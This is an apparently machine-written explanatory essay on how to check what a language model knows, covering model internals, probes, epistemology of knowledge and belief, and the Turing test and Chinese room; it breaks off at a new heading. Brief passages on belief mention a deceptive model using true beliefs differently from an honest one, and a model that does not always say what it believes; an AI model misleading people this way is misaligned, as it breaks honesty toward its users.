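# Verifying What an AI System Knows and Understands

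## What a language model is and why its knowledge is hard to check

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text, then usually trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. People consult these models about medicine, law, history and code, and say that the better ones know these subjects. When someone has to act on an answer, it matters what that claim means and how anyone could check it.

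Suppose a doctor tells a language model that a patient is tired and has unusually dark skin, low blood sodium and high potassium. The model answers "Addison's disease", a failure of the adrenal glands. The answer is right, but the model could have reached it in several ways. It may have repeated a published teaching case memorised from its training text. It may have given three diseases roughly equal odds and picked the right one by chance. It may have responded only to "tired" beside "dark skin", a pairing that exam writers favour for this disease, and ignored the blood results. Or it may have some understanding of the mechanism, in which the glands stop making their hormones, the salts go out of balance, and the pituitary gland releases a surge of a hormone that also darkens the skin. The doctor cannot tell from one answer which of these happened. The difference matters if the next patient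 has the same tiredness and low sodium but pale skin and normal potassium, which points to a fault in the pituitary itself. Neither the memorised case nor the familiar pairing would help the model diagnose that patient.

*Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) reports that the tool was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. But a model can score well on a medical imaging test without seeing the images. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray test, without the X-rays. On new questions from that test, it beat radiologists by more than 10 percent on average, and some of its written explanations were indistinguishable from the reference ones. This weakens an argument in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026),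 which scored ten models on hospital cases and found a rank correlation of 0.85 between the quality of their diagnoses and the quality of their explanations. The paper concludes that this rules out superficial pattern matching, but it probably doesn't, because a model that had only learned which explanation goes with which diagnosis would show the same correlation.

Even a very capable model's knowledge can be hard to check. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, found with the company's model Claude. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof checkers, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.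 No readable version exists. Alpöge's attempt at one passed 250,000 pages, according to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. So mathematicians can be sure that the result is true and still have very little idea what the model understood in finding it.

### How a model works

A model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", numbered 359, 71 and 66291. The model replaces each number with a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. Attention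 lets "bat" lose its animal associations when "baseball" appears earlier in the sentence.

The list of numbers at one position after a given layer is the hidden state there. Layers add to it and do not replace it, as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, set out. Writing h(n) for the hidden state after layer n, and F for what that layer computes:

h(n) = h(n−1) + F(h(n−1))

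The final hidden state is therefore the sum of the starting vector and every layer's contribution. The weights are the numbers that determine what each layer computes, and large models have hundreds of billions of them.

The weights start out random, as the computer scientist Stratos Idreos explains in Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?*. During training, the network receives text such as "The capital of Germany is" and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually follows. If that token is "Berlin", the penalty is 3.9 for a probability of 2 percent and 0.06 for 94 percent. An algorithm then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty and moves on to more text. The procedure doesn't check whether the text is true, so a history book in which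 the capital of West Germany is Bonn changes the weights in the same way as an almanac.

Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of examples. They use instructions paired with good replies, and people's ratings of the model's own replies. Many models also learn to produce reasoning tokens, which are intermediate text that comes before the answer. After that, the weights stay fixed. A prompt, the text the model responds to, does not change them. It goes in the context window, the text the model can process at one time. Many systems also place the model inside a program that runs searches, executes code or keeps notes, and pastes the results into the context. Van Duijn and colleagues call this program a harness. A checker has to know whether one is running, because a system with a search tool can name Germany's capital even if its weights hold no information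 about it.

### One question from input to answer

Suppose a user types "What is the capital of Germany?" into a system without tools. A typical tokenizer produces seven tokens, one for each word and one for the question mark, and the chat program adds the developer's standing instructions and a marker that opens the reply. Researchers know only in outline what happens next. *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) summarises a three-step account of how a model completes "The capital of Ireland is Dublin". Feed-forward parts add information about the country to the hidden state at "Ireland", the relation "capital of" passes to the last position, and attention in later layers extracts "Dublin". If the same holds for Germany, the model collects information about the country at the token "Germany" and forms the answer at the end of the prompt.

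The model uses its last hidden state to compute a logit, or raw score, for every token in its vocabulary. Suppose only three tokens matter, with logits of 9 for "Berlin", 6 for "Bonn" and 5 for "Munich". A function called softmax raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, which gives 93.6, 4.7 and 1.7 percent. The program then picks a token at random with those probabilities, a step called sampling. If someone asks the question a thousand times, about 64 replies will name the wrong city, even though the model's weights stay the same. A setting that always takes the top token would give "Berlin" every time.

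The logit margin is the difference between two logits, here 3 for "Berlin" over "Bonn". Researchers use it most with yes-or-no questions. If "Is Berlin the capital of Germany?" yields a logit of 5 for YES and 2 for NO, the margin is 3 and YES is about 20 times as probable as NO. With a margin of 0.1, YES would still be more probable, but only slightly, and a user who saw only the top answer could not tell the two cases apart.

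A checker can look for the knowledge at any point on this route. The printed answer is the easiest to get, and anyone with access to the logits can also see how close the alternatives came. Reasoning tokens may not show how the answer arose, even though they look like an account of it. *Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a protocol for grading models as one might grade medical trainees, scores the steps that a model writes down and does not claim that they match the model's internal computation.

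Before a model produces its output, it computes hidden states at every layer and position, and it matters which position is examined. *MicroLens* (2026) followed the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" through Gemma-3-4B, a small model with 34 layers. "Texas" was readable at the word "Dallas" and again, in later layers, at the final "is". Replacing "Texas" with "California" in the hidden state at "Dallas" changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento, but the same replacement at "is" did not change the answer. A hidden state can therefore contain information that the answer no longer depends on at that point.

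### Why nobody can list the facts in the weights

All of these depend on the weights. If a system has no tools and the prompt doesn't mention Berlin, the answer can only come from the weights. But the file that stores them contains billions of unlabelled numbers. Each training text slightly changes a great many weights at once, and each weight is shaped by countless texts, so there is no separate entry for Berlin.

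The parts of the network aren't sorted by topic either. A single neuron, one of the units inside a layer, often responds to several unrelated concepts. Van Duijn and colleagues connect this with superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. A flat sheet has room for only two directions at right angles to each other, but a space of several thousand dimensions has room for far more directions than dimensions if they only need to be almost at right angles. A network can give each concept one of these directions, with some interference between concepts. Each concept is then spread across many neurons. Keller and Eisenmann describe a 2023 attempt to have GPT-4 write a description of each neuron in GPT-2, an older model. The descriptions fitted well for more than a thousand neurons but failed for the vast majority.

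Researchers also disagree about what to look for. Wang and colleagues contrast the hypothesis that knowledge is stored in separate regions, such as particular feed-forward parts, with the hypothesis that the connections between parts carry it. If the connections carry it, asking where the Berlin fact is stored is like asking which single stretch of road contains the route from Munich to Hamburg. Even a successful search would not produce a list of what the model knows, because these studies start from a fact the researcher already has and look for the components that matter to it.

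### Probes and AUC

Researchers can test hidden states for one narrow kind of information at a time, usually with a small classifier called a probe. For example, they label a set of statements true or false, run each through the model, and record the hidden state at a chosen layer and position. They then fit a weighted sum of the hidden state's numbers that is high for true statements and low for false ones, and test it on statements not used in the fitting.

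In this invented example, the hidden state has only two numbers, a and b, where a real one has thousands. The fitted probe is score = 2a − b. The probe gives these results for six new statements.

| Statement | Label | a | b | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin is the capital of Germany | true | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Paris is the capital of France | true | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Dublin is the capital of Ireland | true | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
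| Munich is the capital of Germany | false | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Lyon is the capital of France | false | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Cork is the capital of Ireland | false | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.4 |

The AUC is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case (here a true statement) above a random negative one. Three true and three false statements make nine pairs. The true statement has the higher score in every pair except Dublin and Munich, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking would give 1. Unlike accuracy, the AUC doesn't depend on a cut-off. Calling every statement that scores above 0.5 "true" would get four of the six right, and raising the cut-off to 1.0 would get five right. The AUC can be calculated the same way for logit margins or for a model's stated confidence. Adding 10 to every number in the last column would leave the AUC at 0.89, because it depends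 only on the order of the scores. A high AUC is therefore no evidence that statements given 90 percent confidence are true 90 percent of the time.

### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish what a system can do from what it does on a given occasion. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines performance as how closely behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can cheat and perform well without being competent, or panic and perform badly despite being competent. Millière and Rathkopf criticise researchers who study language models for recognising the first possibility but overlooking the second.

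A model can fail a test of an ability it has, sometimes because the test also requires some other skill. For example, comparing the probabilities a model assigns to "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" often gives better results than asking it which sentence is better, because judging grammar is a different skill from following it. A model may also fail a problem when it must answer at once but solve it when it can produce more reasoning tokens. One process may also interfere with another, as in small networks trained on a form of addition, which had already learned a general procedure for it while memorised answers were still making their results worse.

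Probing a model's internal activity may well reveal linguistic competence that its answers don't show, but it doesn't measure that competence directly. *XCOMPS* (2025), a multilingual test of conceptual knowledge, ranks three ways of examining a model (its explicit answers, the probabilities it assigns, and probes of its internal activity) and treats the probes as a direct measure of competence. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) found that scores improve in that order and concluded that models have more linguistic competence than their answers show. But a powerful enough probe can learn the task from its own training labels, in which case part of the score reflects the probe's learning rather than the model's competence. The Dallas case also shows that the model may not be using a fact at the point where a probe can read it.

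The definition of competence is hard to apply because "ideal conditions" has no natural limit. If a model names Bonn as Germany's capital, then changes its answer to Berlin after a hint that the city lies on the river Spree, one checker will say that the hint removed an obstacle and another that it gave away part of the answer.

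## What would count as knowing something

Whether the model that needed a hint about the Spree knew Germany's capital also depends on what "know" requires. Philosophers have mostly studied propositional knowledge, which is knowledge that something is so. It differs from knowing how to do something, such as ride a bicycle, and from understanding why something is so. *Better Understanding, Understanding Better* (Wei, 2026) discusses the example of a child who learns from someone else that faulty wiring caused a fire but can't explain how.

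Before saying that a system knows a proposition, a checker has to decide what counts as the system. It might be the weights alone, the weights plus a search tool, or a model partway through one conversation. The checker must also decide whether the system has to believe the proposition, where a belief is a state that represents a claim as true and guides behaviour. Two further choices are what a true belief needs in addition so that lucky guesses don't count, and how many related propositions the system must get right. Knowledge doesn't have to be in use. The Gifford Lectures' *The Varieties of Knowledge* gives the example of 7 × 7 = 49, which people know for most of their lives and rarely think about. A claim about knowledge is therefore partly a claim about what the system would do on other occasions, and one answer is a very small sample of those.

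### True belief, justification and luck

The least demanding standard counts any true belief as knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* points out that someone who asks how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria may only want the number who would answer "Vienna". To test a machine by this standard, a checker asks it the question, treats a confident answer as a belief, and marks whether the answer is correct. Most philosophers think that knowledge in the full sense requires more than true belief. If William flips a coin and is convinced for no reason that it will land tails, he doesn't know that it will, even if it does.

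The traditional remedy is to require justification. A subject S then knows a proposition p if and only if p is true, S believes p, and S is justified in believing p. A checker would have to find the system's grounds for its answer and judge whether they support it. Having good grounds isn't enough if the belief isn't based on them. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, Ingrid has excellent evidence that a neighbourhood is dangerous but ignores it, and believes the neighbourhood is dangerous only because she sees a black cat cross the street. Similarly, a language model's printed reasoning may be sound but not be what produced its answer.

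*Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963) showed that a belief can be true and justified without being knowledge. Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a certain job, and he has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. He infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket. His belief is true and justified, but he doesn't know it, because its truth depends on coins he never counted.

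The same thing could happen to a machine. Suppose developers train a model only on reference books printed in West Germany in the 1970s. The model concludes that Germany's capital is Bonn, which lies on the Rhine, so it says today that the capital lies on a river. That is true, but only because the actual capital, Berlin, lies on the Spree. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) argues that common designs for AI agents are prone to such cases. These designs don't clearly separate what an agent has observed from what its model has generated, so a claim can be treated as knowledge even though nothing connects its justification to the fact that makes it true.

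Checking every intermediate step for falsehoods would catch the Bonn case, but not every case in which a belief is true by luck. Suppose Henry drives through a county full of fake barns that look real from the road. He happens to look at the only real one and believes that it is a barn. He didn't infer this from anything false, but he was lucky to be right, and most people who hear the story say that he doesn't know it is a barn. Linda Zagzebski argued in 1994 that adding conditions won't solve the problem as long as a false belief could also meet them. To construct a counterexample, she starts with a justified false belief that meets the added condition, then changes the story so that the belief is true by luck. If she is right, passing a checklist can't show that a correct answer wasn't lucky, as long as an incorrect answer could also pass every check.

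### Reliability, tracking and ability

Reliabilists, following Alvin Goldman, ask how the subject came to have the belief. On a simple version of the view, S knows p if p is true, S believes it, and the belief came from a process that generally produces true beliefs. Fred Dretske liked this approach because it allows frogs and dogs to know things without being able to justify them, and a machine could know things in the same way. A checker can test for this by measuring how often the process gives true answers, but first has to decide what the process is. Suppose a model answers 99 percent of questions about capitals correctly, but only 70 percent of questions about capitals that have moved. The question about Germany's capital belongs to both groups, and the theory has no rule for choosing which figure to use.

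*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) treats reliability as necessary for knowledge but not sufficient. It adopts Ernest Sosa's distinction between animal knowledge, which comes from reliable processes, and reflective knowledge, which also requires the knower to be able to justify its methods of reasoning. A model that can't do this could get a perfect score on a test of capital cities and still lack reflective knowledge of any of them.

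Robert Nozick proposed in 1981 that a belief must track the truth to count as knowledge. The person would not hold the belief if it were false, and would still hold it if circumstances were slightly different but it remained true. The first condition, called sensitivity, is easy to test when the fact is in the prompt. A checker can change a departure in the prompt's timetable from 9:15 to 9:40 and see whether the model's answer changes. Testing a fact in the weights is much harder, because the checker would need to know what the model would have learned if, for example, Germany's capital had stayed in Bonn. Finding out might mean training a second model on altered text. A mathematical theorem could not have been false, so there is nothing to vary.

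Most epistemologists now reject sensitivity because it leads to odd results. It implies that George can know he has hands but can't know that he isn't the handless victim of a deceiving demon, since such a victim would also believe he had hands. Sosa suggested replacing it with safety, which requires that p be true in all nearby situations in which S believes it. Taken literally, this requirement is lenient. Suppose a model answers "Berlin" 936 times in a thousand and names another city the rest of the time. If each answer counts as a belief, the belief that Berlin is the capital is safe, because it is true whenever the model has it. Nozick's condition that the belief must persist would count against this model.

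In his later work Sosa compared a believer to an archer. A skilful shot can still hit the target by luck, if one gust of wind blows the arrow off course and another blows it back. Sosa holds that knowledge is belief that is true because of the believer's skill. The model that diagnosed Addison's disease from "tired" and "dark skin" alone would fail this test, because its correct answer didn't come from an ability to recognise adrenal failure. To apply the test, a checker has to find out which ability produced the answer, for example by altering the blood results. The theory doesn't settle every case. Sosa accepts, for example, that Henry knows he is looking at a barn.

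Timothy Williamson thinks the search for components of knowledge was a mistake. He treats knowledge as a basic state that a subject can have only towards truths, and that philosophers can use to explain other things, such as evidence. On this view, no set of separate tests would add up to a test for knowledge. But Williamson also holds that a subject's total evidence is exactly what the subject knows. This suggests that if a model knows that Berlin is the capital of Germany, it should be able to use that fact to reach other conclusions, such as where to look for the French ambassador.

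### Knowing without believing

Most of these accounts assume that knowing something involves believing it. Colin Radford disputed this in *Knowledge — By Examples* (1966). In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of his case, Albert takes a quiz on English history and thinks he is guessing. He correctly answers that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603, and he gets most of the other questions right too. Radford concludes that Albert learned these facts and never forgot them, so he knows that Elizabeth died in 1603 even though he doesn't believe it. Experiments by Blake Myers-Schulz and Eric Schwitzgebel suggest that many ordinary speakers agree. Some philosophers reply that Albert does have a tacit belief, and others that he doesn't know the date, perhaps because he has no justification for trusting his answer.

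Language models can be in Albert's position. Imagine one that answers a thousand questions about when monarchs died, never gives its top answer a probability above 30 percent, and is right 800 times. A checker who measures reliability will probably say that the model knows many of these dates, while one who requires high confidence will say that it knows none. Checkers face the same choice with hidden knowledge, which is information that researchers can read from a model's internal states but doesn't show in its answers.

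### Five definitions and a platypus

Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, turned five definitions of knowledge into tests for language models. They count a model as believing p if it gives p high confidence relative to the alternatives. They also define a stricter state, belief⁺, which has three conditions:

1. The model believes p.
2. It believes every proposition q that follows from p.
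3. It believes no proposition q that implies that p is false.

They then used Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, to illustrate the definitions with the proposition that platypuses are mammals.

| Definition | What it requires | Proposed test | Verdict on Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| tb-knowledge (true belief) | p is true and the model believes⁺ it | Measure confidence in p, in what follows from p and in what conflicts with it | Does not know |
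| j-knowledge (justified) | p is true, and the model believes it with justification | Check confidence, then look for training text that states p or for sound reasoning | Knows |
| g-knowledge (*sui generis*, or "of its own kind") | The model's "knowledge bank" includes p | None recommended, since on one reading stating p is enough | None given |
| v-knowledge (virtue) | p is true, and the model believes it only because it aims at truth | Trace the answer to its source and show that the model can tell reliable sources from unreliable ones | None given |
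| p-knowledge (predictive) | The model probably tb-knows p and its relevant consequences | As for tb-knowledge, but only for relevant propositions and with some errors allowed | Knows |

Whether Llama knows that platypuses are mammals depends on the definition of knowledge. Llama answered that platypuses are mammals and have fur, but also that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do. Fierro and colleagues took the last two answers together to imply that platypuses are not mammals. This breaks condition 3, so Llama lacks tb-knowledge. It has p-knowledge because "mammals do not lay eggs" is true most of the time. It also has j-knowledge because it correctly listed warm blood, fur and milk when the researchers asked for a step-by-step explanation.

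The model probably didn't contradict itself, though. "Mammals do not lay eggs" is a generalisation like "birds fly", which people accept even though they know about penguins. If it means that mammals typically don't lay eggs, an egg-laying mammal is an exception. The model's step-by-step explanation fits this reading, since it contrasts platypuses with "most other mammals". Its answer to "What is a mammal?" fits less well, because it lists live birth as a key characteristic. The obvious follow-up was to ask the model whether any mammal lays eggs. It would have contradicted itself if it answered "no", while a "yes" would have removed the only evidence against tb-knowledge.

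Condition 2 is also far too strong as it stands. If the Riemann hypothesis follows from axioms that mathematicians already accept, the condition requires them to believe it before anyone has proved it. In practice, Fierro and colleagues recommend testing a large sample of consequences, but their example tests only one for each condition. The result then depends on the sample, and a checker who asked only about fur would have concluded that Llama knew. The verdict on j-knowledge is open to a different objection, the same one raised by Ingrid's black cat. The model wrote its explanation in reply to a separate prompt, and nothing shows that its original answer was based on those reasons.

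Some of Fierro and colleagues' definitions don't match the views of the philosophers they credit. They attribute justified true belief to Nozick and say Gettier challenged his definition, but Gettier wrote 18 years before Nozick proposed his tracking theory. The recent definitions Gettier quotes are Roderick Chisholm's and A. J. Ayer's. Fierro and colleagues also present g-knowledge as Williamson's view and call it relativist, with truth depending on the agent. Under their formal definition, a model could "know" something false, which Williamson rules out. A checker can still use the five tests, but a result on g-knowledge has little bearing on Williamson's theory.

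Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, of whom about 53 were philosophers and 38 were computer scientists. Their answers about language models were as follows; the rest were undecided or objected to the question.

| Question | Philosophers: yes | Philosophers: no | Computer scientists: yes | Computer scientists: no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do language models have knowledge now? | 11% | 54% | 34% | 31% |
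| Could they have it in theory? | 24% | 33% | 55% | 21% |

Only 22 percent of the philosophers and 7 percent of the computer scientists ruled out knowledge in everything non-human. Fierro and colleagues suggest that the two groups disagree about models because they prefer slightly different definitions of knowledge. The responses give this some support, since 52 percent of the computer scientists agreed with the true-belief definition and 49 percent of the philosophers disagreed with it. But 62 percent of the philosophers and 57 percent of the computer scientists agreed with the virtue definition, so the groups must also disagree about what models are like. The respondents were volunteers, mostly from mailing lists, and "now" in the survey meant the models of 2024.

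### Whether models have beliefs

Four of the five definitions require belief, so anyone who denies that models have beliefs can reject most claims about their knowledge. *AI and World Models* (2026) denies it, arguing that nothing happens inside the computer except digital electronics and that people instinctively attribute mental states to anything that can converse with them. That instinct is a good reason not to treat fluent conversation as evidence of belief. But the argument about electronics would also rule out beliefs in humans, because a complete description of a brain in terms of cells and chemicals wouldn't mention beliefs either.

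Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist, has argued that a basic language model doesn't really know anything because all it does is predict sequences. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) replies that this confuses what a system is trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but humans track the truth in some areas because doing so helps them survive and reproduce. Keeping track of which claims are true might likewise help a model predict text. This argument shows only that models could have beliefs, and it doesn't address more general arguments against machine minds, such as John Searle's Chinese room.

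To find out whether they do, Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking for an internal state that marks claims as true or false. They set four conditions, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree. One is accuracy, which means that on questions where the model ought to have learned the answer, the state should mostly mark the true claims as true. Accuracy isn't enough by itself, because other properties, such as being easy to verify online, correlate with truth on almost any list of settled facts. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a probe that seemed to detect truth, but on a set of common facts its accuracy fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent once the set included negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

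That probe also failed the condition of coherence. A state that marks a sentence as true should mark its negation as false and treat paraphrases alike. A checker can test this without knowing the facts. For example, the state should mark as true only one of the claims that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even and that it is odd. But a state that tracked what most Westerners believe might be nearly as coherent as one that tracked truth. Uniformity requires the same method of reading the state to work for different subjects, such as cities and numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein include it for practical reasons, because a checker needs to read beliefs on questions whose answers nobody has supplied. Early evidence was somewhat unfavourable. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found cases in which truth corresponded to one direction in the hidden states for positive statements about cities and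 to another for negative ones.

The remaining condition, use, requires the state to help determine the output as a belief would. Suppose a model advises someone to take an umbrella in the rain. If a researcher changes its internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false, the advice should get worse. This is hard to test in general, because an honest model and a deceptive one would use the same true belief differently. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any model meets all four conditions. If none does, they think it won't be very useful to talk about models' beliefs.

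Interpretationists, following Daniel Dennett, hold that a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent with them predicts its behaviour well enough. They don't require any particular internal state. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts such a definition, but warns that it is often harder to apply to language models than to people or animals. A change of context easily changes what a model seems to believe, and a model may take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

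Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider this instability perhaps the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs. They argue that models represent the world, but leave open whether they have beliefs. One response they suggest is that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs and goals. Another is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and doesn't always say what it believes. The second response is risky because someone checking what a model believes could use it to dismiss any inconsistency as a lie.

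In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) measured how stable models are. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For every case they asked for 16 outputs, including probabilities, decisions and bets. Some of the questions were equivalent. For example, in one they told the model to act if the probability was above one third, in another they said that a missed case was twice as bad as a false alarm, and in a third they offered a bet that would win two points or lose one. An agent that maximises its expected score would give the same answer to all three.

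Smolin and Wilder assumed that a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all 16 outputs. For a yes-or-no decision they used this formula, where the log-odds of a probability x is the natural logarithm of x/(1 − x):

log-odds(yes) = α + β × log-odds(z)

They estimated α and β separately for each question and required β to be positive, so that a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. With invented values of 2.77 for α and 4 for β, the model is equally likely to say yes or no when z is one third. It says yes 94 percent of the time when z is 0.5 and 6 percent when z is 0.2. They estimated z from some of a model's outputs and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the outputs correctly 80 to 95 percent of the time, a measure that works like the AUC. The predictions stayed accurate in a new area or with a new way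 of framing the decision. They were much less accurate for weak models, which often needed a higher probability before acting if the decision took the form of a bet.

So instability is a weaker objection to the best current models than it was to those of 2024, at least for single decisions of this kind. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that they are evidence of belief. One reason is that good prediction seems too easy to achieve, since a thermostat also behaves as if it believed that the room was cold. The models did more than a thermostat does, because one number predicted their answers to many differently worded questions, but how much more belief requires is a philosophical question. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses two answers from functionalists, who define mental states by what they do. If everyday generalisations about belief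 and desire set the standard, AI agents that store their plans in ordinary language should meet it. If psychology sets the standard, they might not, because their internal workings are so different from a human's.

Beliefs should also respond to evidence. The philosopher Grace Helton argues that anyone who can't revise a view in the face of strong counter-evidence doesn't believe it. A model's weights stay fixed while people use it, but Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models adapt to information in the prompt. However, *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that models responded inconsistently to conflicting evidence, and that irrelevant evidence lowered their confidence and accuracy. Smolin and Wilder's main test doesn't measure how models respond to new evidence, because they kept the facts of each case the same across all 16 questions.

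One experiment tested what happens when a model reasons before it answers. Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 wrote five separate pieces of reasoning about the same case, then gave a probability several times after each piece. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. One run of a model may therefore count as believing that a patient has kidney disease while another run, with the same weights and patient, does not. A checker who examines a single run has evidence about that run, but needs to examine many more before saying what the model believes.

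## Whether a machine could understand at all

Several philosophers have argued that no machine could understand anything, or something close to that. If they are right, a doctor who wants to test whether a model understands adrenal failure already knows that it doesn't, and running the model many more times would be a waste of effort. Much of the dispute began as a reaction to the opposite proposal, that good enough conversation should be enough to show that a machine understands.

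### Turing's test

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too meaningless to discuss, and replaced it with a question about a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. Current language models reliably pass short tests of this kind.

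The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing replied that if only the machine's own feelings counted, nobody could know that other people think either. He added that examiners already use a version of his game, the oral exam, to tell whether a candidate understands something or has learned it "parrot fashion". His imaginary examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in Shakespeare's line. The candidate says it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the candidate answers that nobody wants to be compared to one. Each question depends on the last answer, so a prepared speech is little help. A doctor could question a model about Addison's disease in the same way.

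A casual conversation is a much weaker test, because people are easy to fool. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block gives the example of ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's program that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind about their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. Judges can also reject an intelligent machine because its style seems mechanical. Turing accepted that a machine might think in a way quite unlike a person's and lose the game for that reason, so losing is weak evidence that a machine can't think.

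### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, John Searle (1980) argued that a machine could pass the test without understanding anything. He was disputing the claim, which he called strong AI, that a computer running the right program literally understands. His example was a program by Roger Schank that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man is served a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. People infer that he didn't eat it, and the program could give the same answer.

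Searle imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a rulebook in English. The rules tell him which symbols to pass out in response to which other symbols, and he recognises them only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch a story, another the questions, and the symbols he passes out the answers. The rules are so good that his answers look like a native speaker's. The argument then runs as follows:

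1. If running the right program were enough for understanding Chinese, anyone who ran it would understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run any such program by following its rules by hand.
3. He would not understand Chinese as a result.
4. So running a program is not enough for understanding.

Searle argues that a program has syntax, which is rules for handling symbols by their form, but no semantics, which is what the symbols mean. He adds the premise that brain processes produce intentionality, the property a mental state has of being about something. He concludes that brains don't produce it merely by running a program, and that any machine that has it must have causal powers equal to the brain's. He accepts that machines can think, because brains are machines, and he considers it an empirical question whether other materials could do the same. His argument therefore leaves open whether a given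 computer understands, but if it does, the program can't be the whole reason.

According to the systems reply, which rejects premise 1, the man is only one component, and the whole system of man, rulebook and notes understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. But it doesn't follow that the system wouldn't understand, because something inside a person can have properties that the person lacks. For example, a heart weighs about 300 grams, but its owner weighs far more. Searle also considered whether the man would now contain two systems, one for English and one for Chinese. He replied that the English system knows the stories are about hamburgers, while the Chinese system knows only that "squoggle squoggle" comes after "squiggle squiggle". This assumes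 the point in dispute, which is whether the Chinese system knows more than that. His stronger objection is that his opponents have given no reason to think the system understands, apart from its behaviour, whose value as evidence is in question.

Premise 3 is also persuasive partly because readers picture a man with a book. A model that uses 100 billion weights for each token needs roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions per token. At one operation a second, Searle would take more than 6,000 years to produce a single token. That doesn't refute his argument, but people's intuitions about such a process are probably not very reliable.

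According to the robot reply, the program needs a body, with a camera to see and limbs to act. Searle noted that this already concedes that handling symbols isn't enough. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some he sends out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before. The same answer would apply to today's models that accept images, since an image also reaches the model as numbers. But this answer is only as good as his answer to the systems reply, because he again looks for understanding in the man.

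In the brain-simulator reply, a program copies every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker. Searle replaced the computer with a man who opens and closes valves in a huge set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. The pipes produce the right answers, but he thinks it absurd to say that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese. On his view, the simulation copies the pattern of the firings but not their power to produce mental states. This answer is hard to accept because it denies understanding to a simulation that would match the speaker in everything it said and in the organisation of every step that led to it.

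### A machine that looks up every reply

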